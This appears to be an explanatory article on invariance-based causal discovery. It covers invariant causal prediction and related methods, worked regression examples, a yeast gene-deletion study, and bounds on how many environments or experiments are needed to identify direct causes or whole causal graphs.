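# How many training environments it takes for invariance to identify causal structure

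## What does it mean for a prediction to be invariant, and what does that say about causes?

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to infer from data which variables cause which. One approach is to collect data on the same variables under several conditions, or environments, and look for relations that are invariant, meaning they stay the same in all of them. Causal mechanisms tend to persist when their surroundings change, while many correlations shift or disappear, so a relation that holds in every environment may be causal. Non-causal relations may also hold in every environment observed, so the question is how many environments a learner must see, and how they must differ, to rule those relations out.

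*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) uses the simple example of altitude and temperature. Countries differ in how much of their land lies high up, but altitude affects temperature in the same way in all of them. A rule for predicting temperature from altitude, fitted in Switzerland, should therefore work tolerably well in the Netherlands. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature should not, because a cold reading in Switzerland may well come from a mountain, while in the Netherlands it comes from the weather.

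### Structural equations, interventions and environments

The usual way to make this precise is a structural equation model. It has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes, or parents, and a noise term independent of the other noise terms:

X_i ← f_i(parents of X_i, N_i)

The arrow in each equation works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side produces the left-hand side but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which in most of this literature has no cycles. The descendants of Y are the variables reached from Y by following the arrows. Running the equations in causal order generates data, so the model implies a joint distribution over all its variables.

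A structural causal model also implies how the distribution changes under an intervention, which replaces one or more of the model's equations and leaves the rest as they were. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a value, and a soft one changes its distribution, for instance by making its noise larger. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses toy data in which two genes have the same strong correlation with a trait, but gene A causes the trait and gene B only shares a common cause with it. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait and knocking out gene B does nothing, although a regression on the original data would not distinguish the two genes.

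Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and an environment is a condition with its own distribution. Environments don't have to come from experiments. The statistician Peter Bühlmann's examples include ten countries and successive blocks of time in an economic series (*Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, 2018). The learner also doesn't have to know which equations changed, as Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) stress in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the paper that turned invariance into a statistical method. Below, E is the number of training environments, counted by distinct distribution. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so splitting data this way doesn't increase E.

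### Why the direct causes give an invariant prediction

If the environments differ only in ways that leave the target's equation, Y ← f(parents, N), unchanged, then Y given its parents has the same distribution in every environment, even if the other equations change. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial. When the parents equal some value x, Y is f(x, N), which depends on the function f and the distribution of the noise N. The noise is independent of the parents, so observing that they equal x gives no information about it. Since f and the noise distribution are the same in every environment, so is the distribution of Y given its parents.

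The argument holds only if the prediction uses all the direct causes of Y. If Y depends on C and on an unmeasured U, a prediction from C alone depends on the typical value of U for that C, which can differ between environments even when the mechanism behind Y stays the same. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) treats this as the common situation in practice. Indirect causes can't replace direct ones, because if A affects Y only through B, an environment that changes the equation for B also changes the relation between A and Y.

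The economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed this idea before statisticians developed methods around it. He called it "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), he imagines someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road and measures how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. The resulting formula may be very accurate, but it has little autonomy, because a change in any working part of the car can make it fail. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, hold for their part of the mechanism even when other parts change. Haavelmo then states the point formally for a system of equations. Solving the system gives each dependent variable as a function of the outside variables alone. The solved system describes the data exactly as well as the original one, but replacing a single original equation generally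 changes every solved equation, while the other original equations still hold.

Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces today's formal treatments of intervention to this operation of changing one equation and keeping the others, which Haavelmo used in 1943. Researchers had therefore known for decades that causes lead to invariance. According to Bühlmann, the reverse inference, from invariance to causes, received hardly any attention before the work of Peters and colleagues.

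Autonomy is an assumption, and *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three frameworks for causal reasoning, notes that real systems do not always satisfy it. Robert Lucas, for example, blamed the failed predictions of macroeconomic models on equations that changed when policy did. Pearl answers that the description of an intervention should include such side effects, so an analyst should ask what the actual policy does rather than what an idealized change to one variable would do. This is a fair defence of the formalism, but it is less help to a learner who has only a set of environments and no description of how they arose. If the mechanism behind Y changed in one of them, the true causes may fail the invariance test.

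### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

X1 ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. There are two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The learner predicts Y by least squares and may use X1, X2, both or neither.

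The best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 alone is 1, which follows from the equation for Y. For X2 alone, it is the covariance of X2 and Y divided by the variance of X2, or 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). The prediction from both variables uses the difference X2 − X1, which equals the noise in Y plus the noise in X2. Y's noise contributes a share k = σ²/(σ² + 1) of the variance of this difference, so the best prediction is X1 + k(X2 − X1), with coefficients 1 − k on X1 and k on X2. The mean squared errors follow from the same equations.

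| Predictors | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| none | (always predict 0) | (always predict 0) | 20 and 40 |

Among the rules that use any predictor, only the one based on X1 keeps the same coefficients in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate in both, which is why ordinary training does not find it. Empirical risk minimization, the standard method of minimizing average error on the pooled data, gives X2 a coefficient of about 0.94 if the two environments supply equal amounts of data. That works until something changes the equation of X2. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an intervention that holds X2 at one million. The pooled rule then predicts values of Y near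 940,000, while Y still varies around zero. X2 is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the target changes between environments.

Whether X1 gives an invariant prediction in this example also depends on the definition. The noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the distribution of Y given X1 differs between them, although its mean does not. Peters and colleagues require the whole distribution to stay fixed, which rules out X1 and every other set of predictors here. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise variance of Y to change, on the grounds that noise levels vary in real problems and the best prediction does not depend on them. They define an invariant predictor as a rule that is optimal, given the features it uses, in every environment considered. For squared error, this requires only the mean of Y given those features to stay fixed, which is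 a weaker condition. Under either definition, environments can be compared only at predictor values that occur in all of them.

### What a single environment leaves open

Suppose the learner has only the data with σ² = 10. Each row of the table then has one set of coefficients and nothing to compare it with, so every rule is trivially invariant. More data of the same kind would not help, because the following model, in which the arrows run the other way, produces exactly the same joint distribution:

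X2 ← noise with variance 21

Y ← 0.952 · X2 + noise with variance 0.952

X1 ← 0.5 · Y + noise with variance 5

In the reversed model, X2 is the cause of Y and X1 is an effect. No statistic computed from the first environment can favour one model over the other. The second environment does distinguish them if we restrict what may change between environments. To reproduce the data with σ² = 20, the coefficient in the reversed model's equation for Y must be 0.976, so the mechanism it proposes for Y has changed. In the original model, the coefficient is 1 in both environments and only the amount of noise differs.

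For Gaussian data, Peters and colleagues state the general result that, with one environment, the regression on any subset of the predictors satisfies their invariance condition, so their method identifies no causes. Haavelmo had seen this problem in economics, where an observer of one regime can combine the fundamental relations into endlessly many others that also fit the data. The linear Gaussian case is an unfavourable one. Non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear functions or a pattern of conditional independences can reveal the direction of some arrows within a single distribution, but this relies on assumptions about the form of the model, not on invariance.

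### Invariant sets that are not the set of causes

A second environment does not always distinguish the causal rule from the spurious one. If, in the example, only the noise in X1 grows from 10 to 20 and the noise in Y stays at 10, the share k does not change, because it depends only on the noise in Y and in X2. The regression on both variables then gives 0.091 and 0.909 in both environments, so the spurious rule is invariant.

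Using no predictors at all can also pass. In the original example, Y has mean zero in both environments, so predicting zero is optimal in both among rules that use no predictors. The variance of Y doubles, so the empty set fails the stricter definition, but Peters and colleagues construct a case where it passes even that. Let Y be the sum of A, B and noise, where B equals −A plus its own noise, and that noise has the same distribution as A. In the undisturbed system, A cancels out and Y is the noise in B plus Y's own noise. The same is true when A is held at zero. Holding B at zero leaves A plus Y's own noise, which has the same distribution. The distribution of Y is therefore the same in all three environments, although A and B are both direct causes of Y. Exact cancellation of this kind is a coincidence, and Peters and colleagues treat it as one, but near-cancellation is harder to dismiss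 when data are limited.

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) characterizes the invariant sets of observed variables, those for which the full distribution of Y given the set is the same in every environment. He assumes that no environment changes the equation of Y, and that the distribution of Y given a set differs between environments whenever the set contains a descendant of Y or lacks one of its parents. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendant. There are usually several, because a variable that is neither a parent nor a descendant adds no information about Y once the parents are known, so including it preserves invariance. The parents are the smallest invariant set, so identifying them requires looking for the smallest set as well as for invariance. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, uses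 this by keeping only the variables that all the accepted sets share. A learner interested in prediction may instead look for the most accurate invariant rule, which is the aim of invariant risk minimization, the training objective of Arjovsky and colleagues.

### What there is to identify

To identify something is to determine it uniquely from the distributions of the environments. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) defines a quantity as identifiable from a single observational distribution if all models that imply that distribution give the quantity the same value. With several environments, the models being compared must imply the same distribution in each one. At σ² = 10, the two models with opposite arrows match in everything observable but differ in what causes Y, so the cause is not identified there.

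The definition assumes unlimited data from each environment, which separates the number of environments from the number of observations. A million more observations at σ² = 10 would make the estimate of 0.909 more precise but would not help determine the direction of the arrows. A count of environments therefore describes what is possible in principle. In practice, the distributions have to be estimated, and even the test for invariance can go wrong. Patel tried two natural designs for such a test at a nominal error rate of 5 percent, and they wrongly rejected invariant sets 49 and 100 percent of the time.

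It is also a statement about a particular target. The most modest target is the set of direct causes of one observed variable Y, meaning the measured quantities that appear in the equation for Y. In the example, this set is {X1}.

In many machine-learning problems the causes are not among the measurements, so no such list exists. A photograph consists of pixels, and no pixel makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine pictures of cows of which 80 percent show green pasture in one environment and 90 percent in another. The learner should rely on the shape of the animal and ignore the grass, but it must first extract both from the pixels. In their linear version of the problem, Y depends on hidden features Z1 in the same way in every environment, while other hidden features Z2 may be correlated with Z1 and with the noise in Y. The learner sees only X, a mixture of Z1 and Z2, and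 needs a representation that keeps Z1 and discards Z2. Suppose, for example, that the learner in the earlier example received X1 + X2 and X1 − X2 in place of X1 and X2. Regressing Y on either column, or on both, would not give an invariant regression, but half their sum is X1, so choosing among columns is no longer enough. The features in Z1 must be stably related to Y but need not cause it.

The most ambitious target is a whole causal model, meaning the graph together with the distribution of every variable given its parents. Such a model predicts the effect of any hard intervention on its variables. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the rule with a garden in which the season T affects both rain R and the running time D of a sprinkler, and rain and sprinkler make the pavement slippery, S. The joint distribution is the product p(t) p(d | t) p(r |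 t) p(s | d, r). If someone sets the sprinkler to run for d minutes, the factor p(d | t) drops out, because the season no longer has any influence on it:

p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) p(r | t) p(s | d, r)

The other factors stay the same, which is autonomy applied to every variable at once. A learner who knows only that X1 is the direct cause of Y can predict Y when someone sets X1. To predict X2 when someone sets Y, the learner also needs the equation for X2.

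## How many environments reveal the direct causes of one observed variable?

When the direct causes of Y are among p measured predictors, the number of environments required in published results ranges from two to p + 1. Two are enough only if the second environment disturbs the right variables, and which variables are right depends on how the learner chooses among the sets of predictors that pass the invariance test. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) keeps only the variables that all these sets share, while later methods look for the largest set that passes.

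### Invariant causal prediction step by step

Peters and colleagues assume that the equation for Y, including the distribution of its noise, is the same in every environment. Given data from the environments and a tolerated error rate α, such as 0.05, ICP has three steps:

1. Take every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, and test whether Y given S has the same distribution in all environments. In a linear model, this means that the regression of Y on S has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals everywhere. S passes unless the test rejects it at level α.
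2. Keep the variables that belong to every subset that passed. These are the estimated direct causes.
3. For each subset that passed, compute confidence intervals for its coefficients from the pooled data, and count the coefficient of any variable outside the subset as zero. The union of a variable's intervals over all these subsets is the interval for its causal effect.

The earlier example, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, shows how this works when the noise in Y stays fixed. In the base environment, the noise variances are 10 for X1, 10 for Y and 1 for X2. The second environment raises either the variance of X1 to 20 or the noise variance of X2 to 5. With unlimited data, the results for the four subsets are as follows.

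| Subset | Base environment | If X1 is disturbed | If X2 is disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance of Y is 20 | 30: fails | 20: passes |
| X1 | coefficient 1 | 1: passes | 1: passes |
| X2 | coefficient 0.952 | 0.968: fails | 0.800: fails |
| X1 and X2 | coefficients 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.091 and 0.909: passes | 0.333 and 0.667: fails |

If the second environment disturbs X1, the subsets {X1} and {X1, X2} pass. They share X1, so ICP correctly returns X1 as the cause, even though the more accurate of the two invariant rules also uses X2. If the second environment disturbs X2 instead, the empty set and {X1} pass. They share no variables, so ICP returns nothing, although this design also has two environments.

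### Why ICP rarely names a false cause

The proof that ICP controls its errors is short. Let S* be the set of parents of Y. The hypothesis that S* is invariant is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever S* passes, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, and the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. Therefore

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ P(S* passes) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument uses only the test of S*, so ICP needs no correction for testing 2^p subsets. It also holds for environments of any number, strength or type, as long as none of them changes the equation for Y. If the environments are all alike, the empty set passes and ICP will usually return no variables, so the result contains no false causes.

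With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge ICP's output but never shrink it. A set that is invariant across all the environments is also invariant across any subset of them, so new environments can rule out sets that previously passed but cannot add any. The output is the intersection of the sets that pass, and intersecting fewer sets gives a result at least as large. Merging two environments can reduce what ICP identifies, but it leaves more observations for each test. Peters and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between identification and statistical power.

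The guarantee weakens if the assumptions about Y fail. When an environment acts directly on Y, typically no set passes, and ICP identifies no causes. When a parent of Y is unmeasured, the output may include indirect causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it still contains only ancestors of Y, meaning variables from which a chain of arrows leads to Y. This result assumes faithfulness, the condition that variables are never independent just because effects along different paths cancel.

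They also tested the guarantee on simulated data from 100 random linear Gaussian settings, with 1,000 datasets per setting and two environments per dataset. ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below the intended 5 percent, while every competing method had rates of 40 percent or more in some settings. But ICP was best at finding exactly the right set in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

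### Interventions that reveal every parent

Since an empty output satisfies the guarantee, a separate result has to establish when ICP finds all the parents. Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues does this for linear Gaussian models in which the learner observes every variable, one environment is free of interventions and no environment intervenes on Y. Given unlimited data, ICP returns exactly the parents of Y under any one of three conditions:

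- **Hard interventions.** For each predictor, some environment fixes that predictor alone, at a value different from its mean in the undisturbed system.
- **Noise interventions.** For each predictor, some environment changes the noise of that predictor alone. It either multiplies the noise by a factor whose mean square is not 1 or adds a shift that changes the mean or the variance.
- **Simultaneous noise interventions.** A single environment disturbs the noise of all predictors at once, multiplying each by its own random factor or adding its own random shift. These disturbances are independent of one another and have continuous distributions.

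The first two conditions require p interventions and one undisturbed environment, so p + 1 environments are enough. Under the third condition, two environments are enough.

The proof for hard interventions shows why one intervention per predictor works. Suppose that a set S passes, although its regression coefficients differ from the causal ones. The residual then contains a weighted sum of predictors plus the noise in Y. Let K be a predictor with nonzero weight that is not an ancestor of any other predictor with nonzero weight. The environment that fixes K leaves those others unchanged, so the mean of the residual shifts by the weight of K times the difference between K's fixed value and its old mean. This shift is not zero as long as the two values differ, so S cannot have passed. Every set that passes must therefore have the causal coefficients and so contain all the parents. The argument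 does not apply to the case of exact cancellation described earlier, because fixing A and B at zero, their mean, does not shift the mean of the residual.

The third condition depends on the factors being random. Suppose that Y is the sum of two independent causes A and B and some noise. If the second environment raises the variance of A from 1 to 2 and lowers that of B from 2 to 1, the distribution of Y stays the same and the empty set passes. A factor that varies between observations makes Gaussian noise non-Gaussian, which prevents this cancellation. By a theorem of Cramér, a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if each of them is. Any residual that still contains the noise of a predictor therefore changes shape in the second environment, whatever happens to the other predictors.

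The difference between p + 1 environments and two is partly in how the data are grouped. Peters and colleagues introduce the simultaneous case as one in which the analyst pools all interventional experiments into a single dataset, or cannot control which variables an experiment affects. The second environment then contains a disturbance of every predictor, just as the p separate environments did, but the learner doesn't need to know which observation came from which experiment.

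### When one intervention is enough

The conditions of Theorem 2 are sufficient but not necessary, and Peters and colleagues expect that intervening on some of the ancestors of Y will often be enough. Their Theorem 3 gives a case in which a single intervention reveals all the parents, however many there are. One parent must be the "youngest", meaning that no chain of arrows leads from it to another parent, and an arrow from every other parent must point to it. In the second environment, this parent alone is intervened on, either by fixing it at a value other than its mean or by changing its noise as in Theorem 2. If the nonzero parameters of the model come from a continuous distribution, ICP returns all the parents with probability one.

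An intervention on the youngest parent of Y can also reveal another parent that has an arrow into it. Suppose that A and B both cause Y and that A also causes B. In a regression of Y on B alone, the coefficient of B includes part of the effect of A. The size of that part depends on how A and B vary together, which an intervention on B changes, so {B} fails the invariance test. Without the arrow from A to B, the two causes would be independent, the coefficient of B would stay the same, and {B} would pass. ICP would return B and miss A.

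Theorem 3 is about what ICP returns, and a correct output does not always mean that the data determine the answer. In the example above, disturbing X1 is an intervention on the only parent of Y, so the theorem applies and ICP returns X1. But the following model produces exactly the same distributions in both environments:

X1 ← noise with variance 10, then 20

X2 ← X1 + noise with variance 11

Y ← 0.091 · X1 + 0.909 · X2 + noise with variance 0.909

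Here, X1 and X2 are both direct causes of Y, and again only the equation for X1 changes. ICP returns X1 under either model, although X1 is the only parent of Y in one and one of two parents in the other. From these two environments, a learner can therefore tell that X1 is a direct cause of Y, but not whether X2 is. A learner who knows that the environments satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2 does not have this problem, because ICP then returns all the parents of Y whichever model is true.

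### Gene deletions in yeast

Peters and colleagues ran their main test on real data using measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, which Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014. The data include 160 observations of unmodified yeast and 1,479 observations of strains that each lack a different gene. Each deletion had only one observation and could not serve as a separate environment, so Peters and colleagues used two environments, one for unmodified yeast and one for all the deletion strains combined.

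They treated each gene in turn as the target Y and looked for its causes. They tested each claim that gene A affects gene B on the strain that lacks A. To keep that strain out of the training data, they divided the deletions into three groups and trained only on the two that did not contain the deletion of A. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since that deletion changes the target's own equation. They counted a claim as correct if deleting A pushed the activity of B into the top or bottom 1 percent of its range in unmodified yeast. About 9.2 percent of all pairs meet this standard.

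Searching all subsets of 6,170 genes is impossible, so Peters and colleagues first used a standard regression method to select ten candidate causes per target. They then used ICP to test subsets of up to three candidates and kept only the results that identified a single cause. At a significance level of 0.01, corrected for the number of deleted genes, ICP produced eight cause-target pairs that they could check, and six were correct. Among the eight highest-ranked pairs from each competing method, at most two were correct. Random guessing would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting more than four of eight right.

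The result is good evidence that two environments can carry causal information even when nobody designed them for this purpose. It is weaker evidence about direct causes, because the check also counts indirect effects as correct. The precision also depended on how strictly the researchers screened out badly fitting models. With a looser threshold, they found 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. The original eight pairs are also very few out of roughly nine million possible combinations of a deleted gene and a target, partly because the search was restricted.

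A second application shows that a learner can obtain two environments from a single observational dataset by splitting it on any variable that Y does not influence. Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived more or less than ten miles from a four-year college, and asked what causes a pupil to complete a bachelor's degree. Of the 8,192 subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two variables had 90 percent confidence intervals that excluded zero. The pupil's test score had a positive effect and having a father without a college degree had a negative one, but no experiment exists to check these results.

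### Looking for the largest invariant set

ICP returns nothing whenever the environments leave the distribution of Y unchanged, because the empty set then passes. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, avoid this by also taking accuracy into account. They assume that the mean of Y given the important variables, which are its parents in a causal model, is the same linear function in every environment, and they allow the noise variance to change. Their method, EILLS, chooses coefficients β that minimize

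Σ_e E[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ · Σ_j Σ_e (E[(Y − βᵀX) X_j])²

where e runs over the environments and j over the predictors with nonzero coefficients. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalizes any selected predictor that is correlated with the residual in some environment, which happens when the coefficients are not the best ones for that environment. If γ is large enough, only invariant sets remain competitive, and the first term picks the most accurate of them. A set that lacks a parent can therefore lose on accuracy, even if no environment shows it to be unstable.

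Let ε be the difference between Y and its prediction from its parents, and call a predictor spurious if its covariance with ε, averaged over the environments, is not zero. Fan and colleagues require that, for every subset of predictors containing at least one spurious predictor, the best linear coefficients for predicting Y from that subset differ between at least two environments. Under this condition and standard regularity assumptions, the causal coefficients uniquely minimize the objective for large γ. The condition can hold with only two environments, however many predictors there are.

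Fan and colleagues call the condition nearly minimal. If it fails for Gaussian data, some set that includes variables outside the true set also gives the same conditional mean in every environment, so a method that compares only conditional means cannot tell which set is right. They illustrate this with a model in which X1 causes Y, and X2 equals s · Y plus noise, where each of two environments has its own s. With their choice of variances, the condition holds unless the two values of s are equal or their product is 1. For s = 2 and s = 0.5, the regression of Y on X2 has coefficient 0.4 in both environments, so X2 looks as stable as X1. But the residual variance is 0.2 when s = 2 and 0.8 when s = 0.5, so the stricter test in ICP would reject X2.

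Fan and colleagues simulated 12 predictors, three of them parents of Y, in two environments that differed in the equations of two predictors. With 1,000 observations per environment, ICP still missed parents, while EILLS estimates approached the true coefficients. With 200 observations per environment, EILLS had an average squared error of about 0.1, compared with about 4 for ordinary least squares on the pooled data.

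*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to relations of any shape, fitted with neural networks. Its condition uses conditional means instead of linear coefficients. If adding the variables in S to the parents would change the pooled prediction of Y, the mean of Y given S must differ between at least two environments.

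They also determine what the largest invariant set contains when the interventions do not suffice to isolate the parents. Assuming faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no intervention on Y, it consists of three groups of variables:

- the parents of Y
- the children of Y that the interventions leave unaffected, meaning those that are neither targets themselves nor descendants of another child that is a target
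- the other parents of these unaffected children

The set therefore shrinks to the parents once the environments include interventions on every child of Y that is not a descendant of another child of Y. Apart from degenerate cases, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. The interventions can all take place in the same environment, so two environments are enough for any number of predictors. If Y has no children among the predictors, an ordinary regression in one environment finds the parents, though the learner would have to know that Y has no such children.

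The extra variables can improve prediction. Gu and colleagues call the largest invariant set the "pragmatic direct causes" because it keeps predicting correctly as long as future interventions affect only variables that the training environments have already disturbed. In the example with X1 disturbed, using both variables gives a mean squared error of 0.909, compared with 10 for X1 alone. The rule that uses both variables remains valid until the equation for X2 changes.

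### Too few variables or too many

ICP needs environments that rule out invariance for sets that omit a parent of Y, which usually means disturbing the causes of Y. Methods that seek the largest invariant set need environments that disturb the effects of Y. Intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others helps neither approach. Patel states the two requirements separately because either can hold without the other, and the example shows both cases. When the second environment disturbs X1, ICP returns {X1} and the largest invariant set is {X1, X2}. When it disturbs X2, ICP returns nothing and the largest invariant set is {X1}.

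Fan and colleagues describe their condition as weaker than the one ICP needs. That is true if ICP has to reject every set whose regression differs from the causal one, as it does under Theorem 2. But ICP can succeed even when it accepts some of these sets, because intersecting the accepted sets removes the extra variables. When X1 is disturbed, ICP returns the right set even though Fan and colleagues' condition fails.

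When X2 is disturbed, the largest invariant set is the set of Y's parents in the original model, but not in another model that produces the same two distributions. In this second model, Y has no causes and a variance of 20, X1 equals 0.5 · Y plus noise with variance 5, and X2 depends on Y as before. X1 is now a child of Y that the disturbance does not affect. The largest invariant set is {X1} in both models, but X1 is a parent of Y only in the first. ICP returns the empty set in both, so it includes no false causes.

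*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of ICP with the largest invariant set when data are unlimited. The output of ICP lies between the empty set and the parents. The largest invariant set lies between the parents and the Markov blanket, which consists of the parents, the children and the children's other parents. The two sets are therefore lower and upper bounds on the set of causes. Each new environment can only add variables to the output of ICP and remove them from the largest invariant set. The paper also shows that finding invariant sets is computationally hard in general.

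When the bounds meet, they determine the parents. In the example, three environments are enough, one undisturbed and one for each predictor, which matches the p + 1 of Theorem 2. Two are also enough if the second environment raises both the variance of X1 to 20 and the noise variance of X2 to 5. The empty set then fails because the variance of Y changes, and both sets that contain X2 fail because their coefficients change. Only {X1} passes, so it must be the set of parents, because the true parents always pass.

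## How many environments reveal a whole causal graph?

Finding the direct causes of every variable would give the whole causal graph, but a learner cannot do this by running ICP once per variable on the same environments. ICP requires the target variable's equation to stay the same across environments. If every variable met this requirement, the environments would not differ and would carry no information, as Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) point out in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. Methods for whole graphs therefore rely either on an experimenter who knows which variables each environment disturbs or on an assumption about how environments differ. For N observed variables, the resulting environment counts include N − 1, about log₂ N, and three.

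### What observational data leave open

Suppose X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply this pattern. The graph X → Y ← Z joins the same pairs of variables but implies the opposite. Its two causes, X and Z, are independent but become dependent once Y is known, because if one does not account for the value of Y, the other probably does.

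Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Its members have arrows between the same pairs of variables, though not always in the same direction. They also share every case where two non-adjacent variables both point to a third. If faithfulness holds, unlimited data from one environment identify the class. Choosing among its members requires more assumptions or more environments.

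*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts the 25 acyclic graphs on three variables into 11 such classes. Four classes have a single member, so observation alone identifies those graphs. The largest class contains the six graphs in which every pair of variables is adjacent. These graphs imply no independences, so observation cannot reveal the direction of any arrow. With N variables, the corresponding class has N! members, one for each possible causal order.

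### Randomizing one variable at a time

Randomizing a variable is a hard intervention that sets its value by chance. It removes the arrows into that variable and leaves all others in place. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that N − 1 such experiments are enough to identify any acyclic graph over N > 2 variables. They also prove that no strategy can guarantee success with fewer if each experiment randomizes at most one variable.

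The paper illustrates the proof with a graph in which Z causes X and Y, and Y causes X. The experimenter first randomizes X. Neither Y nor Z responds, so X causes neither of them, but they might cause X or have no connection to it. The same experiment shows that Y and Z are adjacent, because randomizing X does not affect the link between them. The experimenter then randomizes Y. X responds and Z does not, so Y causes X but not Z. This experiment also shows that X and Z are adjacent. Since Z is adjacent to both X and Y and neither causes it, Z must cause both. The two experiments identify all three arrows, so the experimenter does not need to randomize Z.

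The last variable never needs its own experiment, because the experiments on its neighbours show the direction of each of its arrows. But N − 2 experiments may not be enough. If the two variables without their own experiments are adjacent and both cause all the others, the experiments show that the two are adjacent but not which one causes the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not improve this worst case.

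These counts depend on combining experiments with tests of conditional independence. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, an experimenter who instead varied one gene in each pair while holding the other eight constant would need up to 295,245 experiments.

### Randomizing many variables at once

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) allow each experiment to randomize any number of variables independently. What an experiment reveals about a pair then depends on how many of the two it randomizes:

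- If it randomizes one of them, it shows whether that variable directly causes the other.
- If it randomizes neither, it shows whether they are adjacent.
- If it randomizes both, it shows nothing about the pair.

To determine the causal relation between two variables, the experimenter must randomize one without the other at least once. The experimenter must also either observe both when neither is randomized or randomize the second without the first.

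A binary code gives an efficient design. For N = 8, the variables have labels from 000 to 111. Each of three experiments uses a different digit of the label and randomizes the variables for which that digit is 1.

| Experiment | Variables randomized |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 2 | 010, 011, 110, 111 |
| 3 | 001, 011, 101, 111 |
| 4 | none |

Any two labels differ in at least one position, so for each pair of variables, some experiment randomizes one without the other. For 010 and 110, experiment 1 shows whether 110 causes 010, experiment 2 randomizes both and shows nothing about the pair, and experiment 3 randomizes neither and shows whether they are adjacent. Variable 111 is the only one randomized in all of the first three experiments, so they cannot reveal an arrow into it. The fourth experiment, which is purely observational, is needed to detect such an arrow. With seven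 variables, the label 111 is not needed, so three experiments are enough.

In general, log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are sufficient for N variables and necessary in the worst case. For the 6,170 yeast genes discussed earlier, that would be 13 experiments instead of 6,169, if it were possible to randomize thousands of genes at once. Limiting how many variables each experiment can randomize raises the count. Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 7 experiments for 64 variables without a limit, 19 if each experiment can randomize at most eight variables, and 63 if each can randomize only one.

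The saving also depends on randomization, which produces many combinations of values within one experiment. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) instead considers experiments that hold variables at chosen values. It constructs a family of 2^(m²) graphs that observation cannot distinguish, for which each experiment has at most 2^m possible results. Telling all the graphs apart therefore takes at least m experiments, however many variables each experiment fixes.

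For all their counts, Eberhardt and colleagues assume that the experimenter knows which variables were randomized, that the graph has no cycles, and that no hidden variable causes two of the observed ones. They also assume faithfulness, perfect knowledge of the independences in each experiment, and a sample whose selection does not depend on the variables. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) shows that when hidden variables and selection are possible, N − 1 single-variable interventions no longer suffice, and in the worst case the experimenter must intervene on all N variables.

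### Environments that nobody designed

The targets of an intervention may be uncertain even in a laboratory. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) gives the example of gene editing, which can alter genes other than the intended one, and estimates the graph and the targets together. When environments are countries or time periods, nobody chose any targets.

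Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Causal Structures Using Regression Invariance*, assume a linear model in which all coefficients stay the same while the noise of some unknown set of variables changes. Suppose that X1 causes X2 with coefficient a, and that their noise variances are v1 and v2. The regression of X2 on X1 has coefficient a in every environment. The reverse regression has coefficient

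a·v1 / (a²·v1 + v2)

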